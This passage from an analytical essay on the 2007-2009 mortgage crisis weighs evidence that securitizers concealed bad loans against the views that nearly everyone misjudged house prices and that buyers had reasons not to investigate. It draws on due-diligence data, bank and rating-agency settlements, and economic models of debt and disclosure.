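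The unreviewed loans may matter more than the waivers. Suppose a securitizer is offered 5,000 loans and has a random 750 checked. At Clayton's average rates, 210 fail, and the securitizer waives 82 of these and sends back 128. Of the 4,250 unchecked loans, 1,190 would have failed, and they all go into the pool. The pool then holds 1,272 failing loans out of 4,872, or 26 percent, compared with 28 percent before the check. Real samples were not always random. A securitizer might pick the loans that worried it most, and the rest would then fail less often. But with a random sample, the securitizer could have estimated the failure rate among the unchecked loans from its own report.

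Securitizers used the results to bargain. According to Beal, clients hired Clayton to spot problems, negotiate a lower price, obtain stronger promises from the lender and occasionally enlarge the sample. The lower price benefited the securitizer, and investors did not learn why it had paid less. Clayton's reports belonged to its clients. Beal knew of no securitization in which investors or rating agencies had received the exception reports, and of no prospectus that mentioned Clayton's work.

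Johnson testified that Clayton offered its data to Fitch and Standard & Poor's in 2006 and to Moody's in 2007. He recalled that most of the rating agencies said they "loved it", but none would use it. He thought any agency that used the data would have lost market share, because securitizers would have gone to a more lenient rival. None of the three agencies could immediately confirm a meeting to HousingWire, so this account depends on Johnson's testimony.

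Clayton objected to how people read its figures, which Beal told the commission "should not be viewed in isolation" because lenders had different guidelines and clients had different limits. A loan could fail to meet the guidelines because nothing in the file supported the house's value, or because the borrower's credit score was 640 where the lender required 650. Clayton graded loans from 1 (the best) to 3, but a loan's grade did not determine whether it would perform. Clayton also did not check whether the documents in a file were genuine, so a loan with well-forged documents could get the best grade.

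The objection is fair in that the figures don't show that 28 percent of the loans were going to default, let alone that 46 percent were "bad loans", as HousingWire described everything outside the top grade. It is less help to securitizers who promised in a prospectus that the loans complied with the guidelines, because Clayton had measured whether they did.

The price of the checks can't explain why investors never saw them, because the securitizer had already paid for them. In 2015 new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules on due diligence took effect, and JPMorgan published detailed loan-by-loan findings from three firms on a pool of large mortgages, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *First Jumbo MBS Subject to SEC's Due Diligence Disclosure Requirements* (2015). Such findings are still filed publicly, as in AMC Diligence's *Form ABS Due Diligence-15E* (2025) on JPMorgan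 loans.

### What JPMorgan acknowledged

In November 2013 JPMorgan agreed to a $13 billion settlement over mortgage securities sold by the bank itself and by Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, two businesses it had taken over in 2008. According to the Justice Department's (2013) description of the agreed statement of facts, JPMorgan regularly told investors that the loans complied with underwriting guidelines. On a number of occasions, however, its employees knew that loans did not comply and allowed the bank to securitize and sell them without telling investors.

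The Los Angeles Times' *How JPMorgan (sort of) copped to mortgage fraud* (2013) describes two cases from that statement. In one, a due-diligence firm told the bank that 6,238 of 23,668 sampled loans were substandard, and JPMorgan waived about half of them into its securities. In the other, staff concluded that many borrowers had overstated their incomes in several loan packages from one seller. They wanted to check every loan and reject the suspect ones, but executives overruled them.

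The Justice Department announced that JPMorgan had acknowledged "serious misrepresentations to the public" in the settlement. Marianne Lake, the bank's finance chief, told analysts that the bank had not done so (Carrier Management 2013). She said it had accepted the statement of facts without admitting that it had broken the law.

Alayne Fleischmann, a former JPMorgan employee who checked the quality of loans and lost her job in February 2008, goes further than either, alleging a "massive criminal securities fraud". According to the law firm Bilzin Sumberg's *Former JPMorgan Chase Insider Blows the Whistle* (2014), she said that reviewers had found many overstated incomes and that managers then pressured them. Her story resembles the one in the statement of facts, but the bank did not concede her allegation of a crime.

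The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with JPMorgan states that the parties reached it without any trial, adjudication or finding of fact or law. It left open criminal charges and claims against individuals. A bank may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and prosecutors may accept because they doubt that they would win. So Griffin goes too far, at least for JPMorgan, when he writes that banks "confirmed" the details of fraud in their settlements. JPMorgan accepted a set of facts, and the legal conclusion that they amount to fraud is Griffin's own.

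Griffin's other evidence on this point is suggestive. He and two co-authors found that employees who had worked on these deals kept their jobs and were promoted at about the same rate as colleagues elsewhere in the banks. This was true even of senior employees who had signed documents for deals that were later part of settlements. Griffin infers that these employees had done what their superiors wanted, but they could also have kept their jobs because their superiors saw nothing unusual in the work.

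### What the rating agencies acknowledged

Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In announcing the settlement, the Justice Department said the suits accused the company of issuing inflated ratings and falsely calling them independent. Standard & Poor's did not have to admit wrongdoing, PBS reported, but it agreed to a detailed account of its conduct.

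The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* on Standard & Poor's begins with the agency's CDO model. In 2004 the head of its global CDO group wanted an update that would do little harm to one part of the business and raise some ratings by two or three notches to win market share in another. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes. A new version was due in July 2005, but managers slowed its release after an investment bank complained that the agency would lose business by using it.

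According to the statement, the agency's surveillance group, which followed MBS after the initial rating, circulated a spreadsheet called "Subprime_Trouble" in November 2006. In more than half of the subprime deals the agency had rated that year, seriously late loans already amounted to at least a quarter of the protection below the lowest rated tranche. According to minutes from January 2007, the housing bubble was deflating and tranches rated A and below were in trouble in 80 percent of deals.

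On February 7 the group's staff recommended public warnings on tranches from about 30 deals. Five days later a committee that included people who rated new deals approved warnings on 18 tranches from 11 deals. The head of surveillance wrote that she was "fine with where we are". But several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives blocked downgrades for fear of losing business.

By June, Standard & Poor's analysts had rerun 18,000 ratings and found that, on average, seriously late loans exceeded all the protection available to tranches rated BBB or lower. On July 10 the agency announced warnings on 612 classes of securities. Until that day it had kept rating CDOs backed largely by subprime MBS without adjusting its method for the downgrades its own analysts expected.

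This is the clearest documented case of a firm that knew something its customers needed to know and kept selling. But it covers about five months in 2007, after investors had bought most of the CDOs. The earlier record, from 2004 and 2005, shows commercial pressure on a model, which is different from knowing that the ratings were false.

Moody's settled in January 2017 for $864 million. It acknowledged that from 2004 it rated certain CDO tranches Aaa, its top grade, by a more lenient standard than its published one. In 2006 it formally authorized that standard, or an even looser one, for all its top-rated structured securities. According to the Justice Department, "many arrangers and issuers" knew about the practice, but Moody's published nothing about it to the general market. Another Justice Department document from the settlement shows that Moody's managers had targets for both market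 share and rating quality, and that senior executives largely left them to resolve the conflict between the two.

Moody's stressed that the settlement contained no finding that it had broken the law and no admission of liability, according to JD Supra's *Moody's Settles RMBS, CDO Ratings Claims*. Even so, the acknowledged facts fit the concealment view better than anything in the other two settlements. Many sellers knew what a Moody's Aaa had come to mean, but the buyers who relied on it had only the published standard.

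### Why so many firms behaved alike

*The Causes of Fraud in the Financial Crisis of 2007 to 2009* (Fligstein and Roehrkasse, 2016) explains the misconduct by looking at competition and each firm's markets. A few dishonest people can't explain the misconduct if it was this common. The supply of mortgages began to shrink around 2003, and lenders protected their profits by lowering standards and by predatory lending, which means pushing borrowers into loans that harm them. Banks that both made loans and sold securities then deceived investors to hide how the loans had been made and to raise the value of their other products.

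Fligstein and Roehrkasse accept that deregulation and complicated products made fraud possible, but think neither explains why firms committed it. They argue that a firm active in several linked markets had both a motive and an opportunity to carry misconduct from one market into the next, a pattern they call "crimogenic tiers". A bank that stopped would also have lost ground to its rivals. Yue (2022), in *Neil Fligstein*, a review of Fligstein's later book on the crisis, quotes his remark that backing off "would have seemed like surrender to other firms".

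Their argument is a problem for the divided-knowledge view, because they expect firms that spanned the chain to be especially likely to deceive their customers rather than pull back. But they identify fraud largely from regulatory settlements, and regulators may have pursued big integrated banks because such banks were visible and could pay. Little of the market is also left to compare these banks with, since by Griffin's count the Justice Department's settlements with 11 banks cover more than 70 percent of it by value.

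### How a divided chain helps someone hide things

Clayton knew which loans had failed its checks but not which ones its client bought, and it never reviewed the prospectus. The rating agency saw the data in the prospectus, and the investor saw the prospectus and the rating, but neither saw Clayton's reports. Only the securitizer had both the reports and the prospectus, so only it could easily tell that they disagreed. It could conceal this without bribing or silencing anyone, because each of the others had done a limited job and handed over the result.

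The divided chain also let a bank profit from what it knew. According to an SEC order, Credit Suisse made claims against lenders over faulty loans it had already sold to trusts, and kept the money. To make those claims, it had to know the loans had problems. The trusts had no staff to ask where the money went. Credit Suisse paid $120 million to settle these and related charges.

Even a buyer who asked might not have received accurate information. MBIA, a bond insurer, sued J.P. Morgan over a mortgage deal, claiming that the bank had withheld due-diligence results and delivered an altered version. According to the law firm Orrick, the judge left a jury to decide whether MBIA had been justified in relying on the bank, so MBIA's claim remains an allegation.

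The boundaries that Vaughan blamed for structural secrecy could also help a seller hide information, so evidence that firms divided the work does not rule out concealment by any of them.

### Knowing about bad loans and knowing about combined losses

Knowing that a pool contains bad loans is different from knowing which loans are bad. This distinction mattered in a New York State case against DLJ, a securitizer owned by Credit Suisse. The plaintiff claimed that DLJ had independently discovered defects in 480 loans that nobody had reported to it. The judge required proof for each loan and found it for 34. For the others, the plaintiff relied mostly on general evidence, such as DLJ's concerns about overall loan quality and its demands that lenders buy loans back. Investors would have wanted to know about these problems, but the evidence could not establish what DLJ knew about a given loan.

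A securitizer that hid the poor quality of its loans could still have honestly believed that a CDO's AAA tranches were safe, if it underestimated default correlation. The CDO described earlier holds $1 million of BBB tranche from each of 100 pools, and its AAA tranches lose money only if losses exceed $24 million. Suppose investors think each BBB tranche has a 5 percent chance of being wiped out, but the securitizer knows from its private reports that the true figure is 15 percent. If the pools fail independently, about 15 will fail, and the chance that more than 24 fail is still below 1 percent. If they all fail together, the chance that the AAA tranches lose money is 15 percent.

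The two kinds of knowledge are connected, however. If lenders across the country misreported loans in the same way, the pools shared a weakness, and a securitizer that saw similar faults in many pools had reason to doubt that the pools would fail independently. In a statement, the consultancy PF2 Securities makes this argument about one CDO, whose assets included loans by New Century and other subprime lenders. PF2 says that undisclosed facts about appraisals and due diligence were directly relevant to how correlated the mortgages' defaults would be.

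Bad lending may also have helped cause the fall in house prices that led to losses in many mortgage pools at once. In zip codes where the lenders with the worst misreporting had a large share of the market, Griffin and his colleagues found that house prices rose 60.9 percent from 2003 to 2006 and then fell 32.5 percent by 2010. Where those lenders had a small share, prices rose 25.9 percent and then fell 5.4 percent. Griffin says the comparison doesn't prove causation. Even if it did, a bank that misled its customers might not have understood its own effect on house prices.

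The evidence that anyone knew about correlation itself comes mainly from the rating agencies. Griffin quotes a Moody's analyst who warned that correlations would be "a big problem" because higher correlations would make the top rating harder to achieve. Moody's had also developed and tested a method that accounted more fully for the correlation between MBS tranches. This shows that its analysts saw the issue and the commercial cost of addressing it. Griffin doesn't claim that the agencies foresaw how national lending practices would make house prices move together.

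He says researchers have reached no consensus on whether senior bankers expected the crash, and he does not claim that they did. He also has to explain why the banks themselves suffered heavy losses. He suggests that the bankers were pessimistic about subprime loans, thought that bets against the lower tranches protected them, and did not expect the market to collapse before they could sell their AAA holdings. If he is right, they knew more about the loans than their customers did but misjudged what would happen when the loans failed together.

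## The view that everyone misjudged house prices

If a house is worth more than the debt on it, a borrower in trouble can sell or refinance, and a lender who forecloses gets most of the money back. Someone who was sure prices would keep rising could therefore know a pool was full of doubtful loans and still consider it a sound investment. The third view is that nearly everyone in the chain thought this way.

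Foote, Gerardi and Willen make a detailed case for this view in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012). The economists, who worked at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, set out twelve facts about the mortgage market and conclude that borrowers, lenders and investors acted sensibly on beliefs about house prices that turned out to be wrong.

### What lenders and investors knew about the loans

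Foote and colleagues examined about 2.6 million foreclosures from 2007 through 2010 and found that 84 percent of the borrowers were paying the same amount when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan. Only 12 percent were paying more. This counts against the popular account in which lenders sold loans that they knew would fail once the low starting payment ended. The 2/28 loan described earlier seems to fit that account, but the 2/28 loans made in January 2007 defaulted more often than those made in January 2005 or January 2006, even though their payments did not rise. Interest rates had dropped by the time the payments were due to change.

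Risky loans had also done fairly well until then. Among borrowers with credit scores below 620 who took out loans before 2006, more than 80 percent had repaid or avoided serious arrears two years later. Failure rates on several kinds of risky loan then rose at about the same time, which suggests a common cause. A lender in 2005 had some reason to think that such loans worked, but this record was weak evidence of what would happen if prices fell, because many borrowers had repaid by refinancing or selling while prices were rising.

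Investors knew that lenders had not checked many borrowers' incomes, because issuers told them. Each loan carried a code such as SIVA, for "stated income, verified assets". The danger that a lender would be careless with loans it meant to sell was also known. In 1990 the journalist Lew Sichelman was already warning that lenders could "peddle questionable loans to unsuspecting investors".

Foote and colleagues give the example of a used car with a broken odometer. A buyer who can't check the mileage suspects the worst and offers very little. If investors had worried in the same way about what mortgage sellers might be hiding, they would have paid less for the securities and lending would have shrunk, but it grew enormously. Foote and colleagues argue that the best explanation is that investors expected rising house prices to cover the losses, whatever the borrower earned.

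The inference works well for loans that sellers openly described as undocumented, since buyers could lower their offers accordingly. It works less well for misreporting, because buyers who don't know about a problem may pay full price. The second mortgages that Griffin found missing from investors' data are an example of this kind of deception.

### Lehman's five forecasts

In August 2005 two analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers forecast the losses on a pool of subprime loans made in the second half of that year. They gave a probability to each of five possible paths for house prices. Foote and colleagues reprint the results, which appear in the first three columns below. The last two columns illustrate how a more worried investor might have weighted the same forecasts.

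| House prices | Loss on the pool | Lehman's probability | Bad outcomes twice as likely | A fall thought most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 1.4% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Rise 8% a year | 3.2% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year | 5.6% | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 11.1% | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 17.1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
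| **Expected loss** | | **6.0%** | **7.7%** | **12.4%** |

The expected loss is each loss multiplied by its probability, added up. With Lehman's weights this is

0.15 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 3.2 + 0.50 × 5.6 + 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1 = 6.0 percent.

Those weights imply that prices would rise about 5 percent a year over the next three years. Foote and colleagues think even the middle forecast was optimistic because, by one well-known calculation, US house prices rose less than 1 percent a year after inflation from 1890 to 2004.

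Doubling the probability of the two bad outcomes raises the pool's expected loss by less than two percentage points, but it matters much more to the owner of a thin tranche. The Lehman analysts wrote that flat house prices would lead to write-offs of the lowest-rated tranches, and that falling prices would lead to massive losses on all but the highest-rated ones. If the BBB tranches of Lehman's pool were wiped out when the pool lost 14 percent, as in Ashcraft and Schuermann's simulation, their owner's chance of losing everything was 5 percent with Lehman's probabilities, 10 percent with those of the two bad outcomes doubled, and 50 percent for an investor who expected prices to fall.

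By February 2012, JPMorgan analysts were forecasting final losses of about 22 percent on a group of deals that held mostly loans from the second half of 2005, nearly four times Lehman's expected loss and about five points more than its worst case. But house prices had also fallen much further than in that worst case, which assumed a drop of 14 percent over three years. An index of prices in twenty metropolitan areas fell by more than 30 percent between 2006 and 2011 (Cheng, Raina and Xiong 2014, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*). In Lehman's table, going from flat prices to a fall of 5 percent a year adds six points to the loss. At that rate, a loss of 22 percent would correspond to a fall of about 9 percent a year, or a quarter over three years. Lehman's analysts seem to have understood fairly well how losses depended on house prices.

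The crash alone does not prove that the analysts' 5 percent figure was too low, because something with a 5 percent chance happens one time in twenty. How slowly the analysts changed their minds is better evidence of misjudgment. JPMorgan reported signs of "stabilization" in house prices from December 2006 through March 2007. Its report of September 20, 2007, was titled "Near bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation), and the title of its report six weeks later began with "UGLY!"

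These reports are imperfect evidence of what anyone believed, because the banks that published them also sold mortgage securities. An analyst who privately expected a crash would have had good reasons not to say so in a report to clients.

### How mortgage managers bought their own homes

Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at what people in the business did with their own money. A manager may package bad loans to earn a bonus, but that bonus gives the manager no reason to overpay for a house. Managers who expected the crash should have sold homes early or at least avoided buying more.

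The sample consisted of 400 people who had registered for the American Securitization Forum's conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents, managing directors and others below the top executives at firms that sold or invested in mortgage securities. Cheng and colleagues used public records to compare the registrants' home purchases and sales with those of two other groups of 400. One group was stock analysts at similar financial firms who covered large companies other than homebuilders. The other was lawyers who did not specialize in real estate, matched to the registrants by age and place of work.

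The managers did not sell early. In 2005, for every 100 homeowners in each group, the managers disposed of 2.4 homes without replacing them, the stock analysts 4.4 and the lawyers 6.0. The managers also bought more that year, making 12.1 purchases of a second home or a more expensive one per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. The gap in purchases between managers and analysts remained after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for already owning several homes, but the gap with the lawyers could easily be due to chance. The managers were especially keen buyers in Southern California, where the boom was bigger than in New York, although few of the people studied lived there.

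All three groups would have done better by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. The managers' trading cost them about 2.7 percentage points more than the stock analysts' did. Among the managers, those who worked for sellers of securities did about 6 points worse than those who worked for buyers. This is evidence against the view that sellers knew a crash was coming, since the sellers had the due-diligence reports.

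The managers were getting richer, so some may have had doubts about prices and bought anyway because they could afford to. The average income of those who bought homes was 37 percent higher in 2004–2006 than in 2000–2003, while the stock analysts' rose by 16 percent. Managers who knew that their high pay would end should have spent less relative to their income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that they did, though the income figures are rough. In 2007–2009 the managers also sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests that they had expected their high pay to last.

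Cheng and colleagues also point out that the managers were not subprime borrowers, so their home purchases don't reveal what they thought of subprime loans. A manager could believe that many loans in a pool listed false incomes and still feel safe buying a home. Some managers may have bet against housing in ways that public records don't show, and an average over 400 people could hide a few who foresaw the crash. The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people in the business generally foresaw the crash, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that some of them knew their loans were bad.

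"Everyone" is an exaggeration. In an early draft of the same study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers had done better with their own homes than the securitization managers had. Academic economists openly debated whether house prices made sense, and a few hedge funds made fortunes by betting that they did not. Gorton, too, thought that many people suspected a bubble. The defensible version of the view is that most people with money at stake thought a large nationwide fall too unlikely to act on.

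### How a neglected risk creates false safety

Foote and colleagues do not claim to know why the bubble began. Low interest rates may have started it, and buyers may then have expected prices to keep rising because they had been rising. Beyond that, they "plead ignorance" and think other honest economists should do the same.

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2010) models how a mistake about an unlikely event can lead banks to create far too many securities that look safe. The model assumes that investors want securities with safe payments and that they entirely overlook certain unlikely risks. The banks may overlook them too.

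Suppose a pool of loans will repay $100 if house prices rise, $90 if they stall and $60 if they fall across the country. Investors who never consider a nationwide fall regard the first $90 as certain, so a bank can sell them $90 of "safe" securities, although only $60 is safe in every case. The bank can sell the other $30 as safe without lying because it, too, has overlooked a nationwide fall.

Then bad news makes investors think of the missing case. They discover that they own a risk they never wanted, and many try at the same time to switch to traditional safe assets such as government bonds. The price of the securities drops sharply. In the model this can happen even if nobody borrowed money to buy them, because there are too many for the investors still willing to hold them.

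The model fits some people in the chain better than others. Lehman's analysts considered a nationwide fall in house prices, called it a "meltdown" and gave it a probability of 5 percent. An investor who read only the credit rating may never have thought about it. A clear warning could help someone who has overlooked a risk, but would do little for someone who has considered and dismissed it. For much the same reason, Foote and colleagues doubt that better disclosure would have prevented the crisis. They would rather ask whether banks and households could survive a 20 percent fall in house prices, however unlikely it seems.

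### Misreported data and easy credit

A forecast of losses depends on what the lender reported about the loans. The household mentioned earlier bought a $225,000 house with a reported loan of $180,000 and an unreported second loan of $45,000. In Lehman's worst case, the house's value would fall to about $193,000. According to the investor's data, the household would still have about $13,000 of equity and could sell the house to repay the loan. In reality, it would owe about $32,000 more than the house was worth. A model that used the reported figure would underestimate how many such households default.

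Foote and colleagues could answer that the forecasts were about right given how far prices actually fell. A model based on the record of earlier loans would also account for misreporting, even if nobody had noticed it, as long as it was no more common in the new loans than the old. But prices fell so much further than in any of Lehman's scenarios that the comparison is only rough. Some of the 22 percent loss may have come from false data, and the table can't show how much.

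A more serious objection is that lending itself may have pushed up house prices. If so, the optimism was partly a product of the loans it was supposed to justify. Foote and colleagues reject this explanation for several reasons:

- The loans were not new. Regulators had approved mortgages with flexible payments for widespread use in 1981, and by 1990 about a third of the loans that Fannie Mae insured had little or no documentation.
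- Small down payments were not new either. In Massachusetts, most buyers were already putting down less than 20 percent before the boom.
- If easier credit raised prices, something else must have made credit tighter again to bring them down. Buyers who expected this would not have bid so much in the first place.

The first two points show that the tools already existed, but lenders used them on a very different scale in the boom. Foote and colleagues agree that credit expanded and that subprime borrowers got most of the increase, but they think this happened because investors expected house prices to rise. Rising prices greatly reduce the expected losses on a subprime loan and hardly affect those on a prime loan, which are tiny anyway, so optimistic investors would put more money into subprime. Both sides would therefore expect this pattern, so it isn't evidence for either over the other.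 The third point is strongest against models in which buyers correctly foresee how credit will change, and much weaker if buyers assumed that easy credit would last.

Griffin found that prices rose faster where the lenders with the worst misreporting were strong. Optimism alone does not easily explain this, unless those lenders sought out places that were already booming. Loose lending could also have pushed up prices, and rising prices could have made loose lending look safe. Cheng and colleagues think that beliefs and incentives can reinforce each other in this way. If they did, investors were learning from prices that false loan data had helped to raise, and the mistake about housing was partly connected to the concealment.

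Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the Washington research organization's website, raises a different objection. It asks where ordinary borrowers were supposed to get sound forecasts of house prices, and whether they should be betting several times their wealth on them at all. It adds that professional investors' mistakes do not excuse mortgage regulators. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not settle what caused the mistake.

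### Why the top CDO tranches did so much worse

Foote and colleagues themselves point to the fact that is hardest to reconcile with their view. Investors lost money on fewer than one in ten AAA tranches of mortgage-backed securities issued in 2006, but on about nine in ten AAA tranches of CDOs built from such securities in the same year. The same banks created both products, and the same fall in house prices hit both. Sellers also paid for the ratings on both, so Foote and colleagues find it hard to blame the difference on who paid.

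They call this one of the great puzzles of the crisis. They attribute it partly to separate groups of analysts using different methods for the two products, but find it hard to see how people working so close together failed to notice the conflict. The explanation, they write, "may well involve the information and incentive structures present inside Wall Street firms". This is a large concession, because their paper argues that information and incentives were not the main problem, although here they mean failures inside a firm rather than a plot against its customers.

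If house prices fell everywhere as they do in the worst case in Lehman's table, BBB tranches from nearly all pools would fail together, and the losses would reach far into the AAA tranches of the mezzanine CDO described earlier. So even with Lehman's optimistic probabilities, those AAA tranches had roughly a 5 percent chance of losing money, when an AAA rating is supposed to mean almost no risk. Optimism about house prices can explain why someone would buy a BBB tranche for the extra interest, but even someone as optimistic as Lehman had good reason to reject the CDO's AAA rating.

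## The view that buyers had reasons not to look

A buyer who accepted an AAA rating on a mezzanine CDO had to overlook a risk that anyone could have worked out from forecasts like Lehman's. The fourth view is that buyers had good reasons not to work it out. Investigating cost money, and most buyers were bound by rules that required only a rating. Some economists go further and argue that such debt trades easily because nobody investigates it.

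### Why safe debt discourages questions

In *Understanding the role of debt in the financial system* (2015), the economist Bengt Holmstrom explains the idea with a pawn shop. A pawnbroker lends $40 on a watch that might sell for anything between $80 and $150. The pawnbroker doesn't need to know the exact figure, and neither does the owner, who gets the watch back by repaying the loan. Someone buying the watch outright would care about its exact value and worry that the owner knew of a fault.

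Holmstrom thinks the markets where banks borrow for short periods work like a pawn shop. Shareholders pay for research because almost any fact about a company changes what its shares are worth. A lender with ample collateral gets the same repayment across a wide range of outcomes, so most facts make no difference. Such lenders trade with "no questions asked" as long as neither side suspects the other of knowing more, a condition Holmstrom calls "symmetric ignorance". A buyer who suspects the seller of knowing more may refuse to trade for fear of getting the worst of what the seller owns, a problem known as adverse selection.

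Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020), in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, turn this into a formal theory. A seller offers a security at price *p*. It will pay *s*(*x*), where *x* is the eventual value of the assets behind it. If the price is fair, a buyer gains from investigating only by avoiding the purchase when the security turns out to be worth less than it costs. Investigating is therefore worth

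E[max(*p* − *s*(*x*), 0)],

which is the average overpayment avoided, counting zero when there is none. A buyer investigates if this exceeds the cost of doing so. Dang and colleagues prove that debt makes the figure as small as possible among securities with the same price and expected payoff. When the figure is below the cost, the debt is "information-insensitive". They also show that the best collateral for such debt is other debt, whose value changes least when public news arrives. Making a security more complicated can even help, because it raises the cost of investigating. "A cost of infinity would be best", they write.

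### How bad news makes investigation worthwhile

Dang and colleagues give a numerical example, restated here in dollars. A bank owns a debt with a face value of $100 and needs to raise $30 by selling a claim on it. A buyer can investigate the collateral behind the debt for 10 cents. In normal times the collateral is worth between $120 and $200, with every value equally likely. The debt will therefore always pay $100, so investigating can't save the buyer any money.

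Then everyone learns that the collateral is worth only between $20 and $120. The debt now pays $68 on average. Someone who buys it for $68 overpays if the collateral is worth less than that. The chance of this is 48 percent and the average overpayment is $24, so investigating is worth 0.48 × $24 = $11.52.

| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the collateral | $120 to $200 | $20 to $120 |
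| Average payment on the debt | $100 | $68 |
| Gain from investigating | $0 | $11.52 |
| Cost of investigating | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Most the bank can raise without prompting an investigation | $100 | $24.40 |

The last figure comes from a smaller claim, which promises $24.50 and sells for $24.40. Its buyer has a 4.4 percent chance of overpaying, by $2.20 on average, so investigating is worth just under 10 cents. The bank can sell this claim without driving buyers away, but the sale raises less than the $30 the bank needs. The debt has lost about a third of its value, while the cash the bank can safely raise against it has fallen by three quarters, which gives Gorton's account of the panic a precise mechanism.

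The example explains less about the years before the panic. Dang and colleagues assume that news this bad has a one in 100,000 chance, so buyers are right to ignore it beforehand. Lehman's analysts put the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices at 5 percent. If such a fall cost the holder of an AAA CDO tranche half the investment, the expected loss on $100 million would be $2.5 million, more than six times the $400,000 annual income in Hardie and MacKenzie's example. A buyer who suspected this would have had good reason to pay for some analysis. Not looking made sense only to someone who already thought the tranche was almost free of risk, and the theory does not explain where that belief came from.

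*Collateral Crises* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2012) models a credit boom in which lenders don't check collateral and so also lend to firms whose collateral is poor. Credit and output grow, but information about borrowers goes out of date, until even a small shock can give lenders a reason to start checking. Gorton and Ordoñez conclude that a planner acting for society would want more investigation than private lenders choose, though not always enough to remove the danger of a crisis.

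### Why issuers might prefer a coarse description

Sellers may also gain from buyers' ignorance. Pagano and Volpin (2008), in *Securitization, Transparency and Liquidity*, explain why an issuer might choose to give vague information even if it will make the security hard to resell and should therefore lower the price first buyers pay.

In their model, a rating correctly gives the probability that a security will default but leaves out how badly it would do in a severe recession. The issuer can publish the details needed to work this out, but only some investors can use them. Suppose half of all deals are worth $104 and half $96, and one third of investors can tell which is which. If the issuer publishes the details, these sophisticated investors bid only for the good deals. The others end up with two thirds of each good deal and all of each bad one, so 60 percent of what they buy is bad.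 They can afford to pay only

0.4 × $104 + 0.6 × $96 = $99.20.

Economists call this a "winner's curse", because an unsophisticated investor who wins a large share has probably won a bad deal. The issuer has to accept the lower price, since the sophisticated investors don't have enough money to buy a whole deal.

If the issuer withholds the details, everyone values every deal at $100. The difficulty returns if the security defaults, because sophisticated investors may then pay to find out what it contains, and a holder who needs cash has to sell at a discount. But only some holders will need cash, so the original price falls by less. The model's formula lowers it by 24 cents instead of 80 if one holder in ten needs cash, all the sophisticated investors investigate, and the resale market stays open. Pagano and Volpin find that issuers prefer the coarse description whatever numbers are used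 in the model.

Issuers don't bear all the losses from this choice. If the resale market shuts, holders may have to sell other assets cheaply or default on their own debts, which harms firms that never owned the security. Pagano and Volpin therefore think compulsory disclosure can help with risky securities but would harm the market for mortgage securities guaranteed by government agencies. Buyers there often agree to a trade knowing only a few basic features of what they will receive. That market stayed liquid throughout 2008 and 2009, so a coarse description evidently does not cause a market to freeze on its own.

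The model is better at explaining why buyers received so little information than why they overpaid, because its unsophisticated buyers know they are at a disadvantage and price securities correctly on average.

### A coarse description still has to be true

Holmstrom gives an example of deliberate vagueness from the diamond trade. The mining company De Beers sold wholesale customers envelopes of stones that matched their orders for weight, color, shape and quality. Customers could not pick out the best stones, which saved everyone the cost of inspecting them. But they could check that an envelope matched its description, and De Beers corrected any mistakes.

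Mortgage investors had a description of what they were buying too, but misreporting often made it false, and securitizers held due-diligence reports that could have alerted investors to other faults. The two sides were therefore far from equally ignorant. Dang and colleagues' theory doesn't allow for a seller who knows more than the buyer, because only the final buyer in their model can obtain private information. Pagano and Volpin likewise assume that the rating agency is honest and that the issuer can't interpret the details it withholds.

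Holmstrom finds it hard to believe that investment bankers colluded to defraud investors, because Wall Street firms traded so much with one another that somebody would probably have exposed the scheme. This is a reasonable argument against a market-wide conspiracy, but it does not apply to the conduct JPMorgan acknowledged, since a securitizer could withhold a report without help from its rivals.

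### When ratings became rules

Many investment managers had another reason not to look beyond the rating. MacKenzie writes that ratings "frequently become rules". In a survey he cites by Cantor, ap Gwilym and Thomas, 74 percent of American fund managers and 78 percent of European ones were bound by minimum ratings. In 2007, the same researchers counted more than 100 federal laws and 50 regulations in the United States that referred to credit ratings.

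A minimum rating makes a manager's own research less useful. A manager who finds that a BB tranche is safer than its rating suggests may be unable to buy it. One who finds that an AAA tranche is weak can refuse it, but will earn less than competitors while the boom lasts. The client might still have gained a great deal from the research, whereas in Dang and colleagues' explanation, investigating isn't worthwhile even for the person whose money is at risk.

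Capital rules gave banks a further incentive. Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. MacKenzie notes that banks could hold much less capital against highly rated securities, especially toward the end of the boom. Suppose a bank needs $1.60 of capital for every $100 of AAA securities and $8 for every $100 of lower-rated ones. If both earn 40 cents a year per $100 after borrowing costs, the return on capital is 25 percent for the AAA securities and 5 percent for the lower-rated ones. The bank gets the higher return because of the rating, even if its own analysts think the rating is wrong.

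These rules explain why buyers wanted AAA securities, but they did not stop anyone from looking further. Holmstrom himself cites research by Manuel Adelino which found that investors had valuable information beyond the ratings. The rules also reward managers who buy tranches they know are weak, so the existence of the rules can't show what managers knew.

### Ignorance as a resource

The sociologists Davies and McGoey (2012) argue in *Rationalities of ignorance* that ignorance is more than a lack of knowledge, and that people involved in the crisis actively nurtured and exploited it. They say it was at times an "institutional alibi".

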